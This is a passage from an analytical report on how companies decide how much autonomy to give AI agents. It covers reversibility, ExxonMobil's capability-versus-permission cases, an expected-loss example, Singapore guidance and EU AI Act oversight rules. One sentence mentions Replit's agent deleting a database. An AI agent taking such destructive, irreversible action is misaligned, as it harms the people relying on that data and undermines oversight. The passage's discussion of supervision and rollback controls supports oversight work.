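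Two systems at ExxonMobil show how a company can consider reversibility when deciding what an AI agent may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of level 4, working towards a goal without step-by-step supervision, but the company allows only level 3, where a person watches, approves important actions and can reverse them. The company limits it because an unsupervised repair could corrupt the data systems that depend on it. The other system helps engineers run oil and gas wells. It could carry out tasks but may only give advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be corrected once it is down the well.

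The drilling system supports the prediction unusually directly, since the company gives cascading errors as its reason for withholding autonomy. But it is a single case, which ExxonMobil's staff chose to illustrate their framework. The case also shows the limits of reversibility. Zheng and colleagues call the system's repairs reversible, but restoring a table doesn't correct the decisions people made from the bad data in the meantime.

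If error compounding predicts where autonomy spreads, companies should allow agents more autonomy as rollback improves, even if the agents' abilities don't change. Containment is meant to make this possible, but the added autonomy can increase total losses. Suppose a company runs ten agent jobs a month. One in 20 spoils data at a cost of $20,000, and one in 1,000 leaks customer records at a cost of $1 million, so each kind of failure costs an average of $10,000 a month. Backups then reduce the cost of spoiled data to $1,000 a time, and the company responds by running 100 jobs. Spoiled data now costs only $5,000 a month, but leaks cost $100,000, because there are ten times as many jobs and backups can't undo a leak. A company that tracks only spoiled data will think its risk has halved, when its total expected loss has risen from $20,000 to $105,000 a month. Each of the 90 extra jobs adds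 an expected loss of $1,050, so it pays off only if it is worth more than that.

Replit's response to the deleted database fits this pattern, since separate databases and better recovery let the agent keep its autonomy. Competition may add to the pressure if Catalini and colleagues are right that companies will deploy agents without checking them. Containment can replace supervision only for the kinds of harm it covers. As a company delegates more, it has to focus more of its remaining attention on messages, payments and access to confidential data, which it can't undo by restoring a copy.

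### International guidance and EU law

Official guidance has moved in the same direction. After a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries recommended that companies have people decide at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relax approvals as agents prove reliable. Whoever controls the system in which an agent works should also be responsible for reversing the agent's effects. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. None of these directly covers a reversible change that many later steps rely on, such as the supplier's new bank details. It makes sense to relax approvals only when agents have proved reliable at similar work.

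In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs controls that work in time, such as confirmation before the action, a way to undo it where possible, and limits that the company using the agent can adjust. Article 14 asks for appropriate and proportionate measures, so a person does not have to approve every irreversible action. Nannini and colleagues also pass on a warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. An employee who has to approve hundreds of actions a day is in that position.

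These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, so companies still lack a finished standard for human oversight.

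Even then, the law will classify systems by their use, not by how far their errors spread. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, although a mistake about one applicant seldom affects the next vacancy. The invoice agent is not high-risk unless it also judges people's creditworthiness, even though one wrong account number can misdirect a year of payments. Each company that uses agents like that will have to decide where to check their work.
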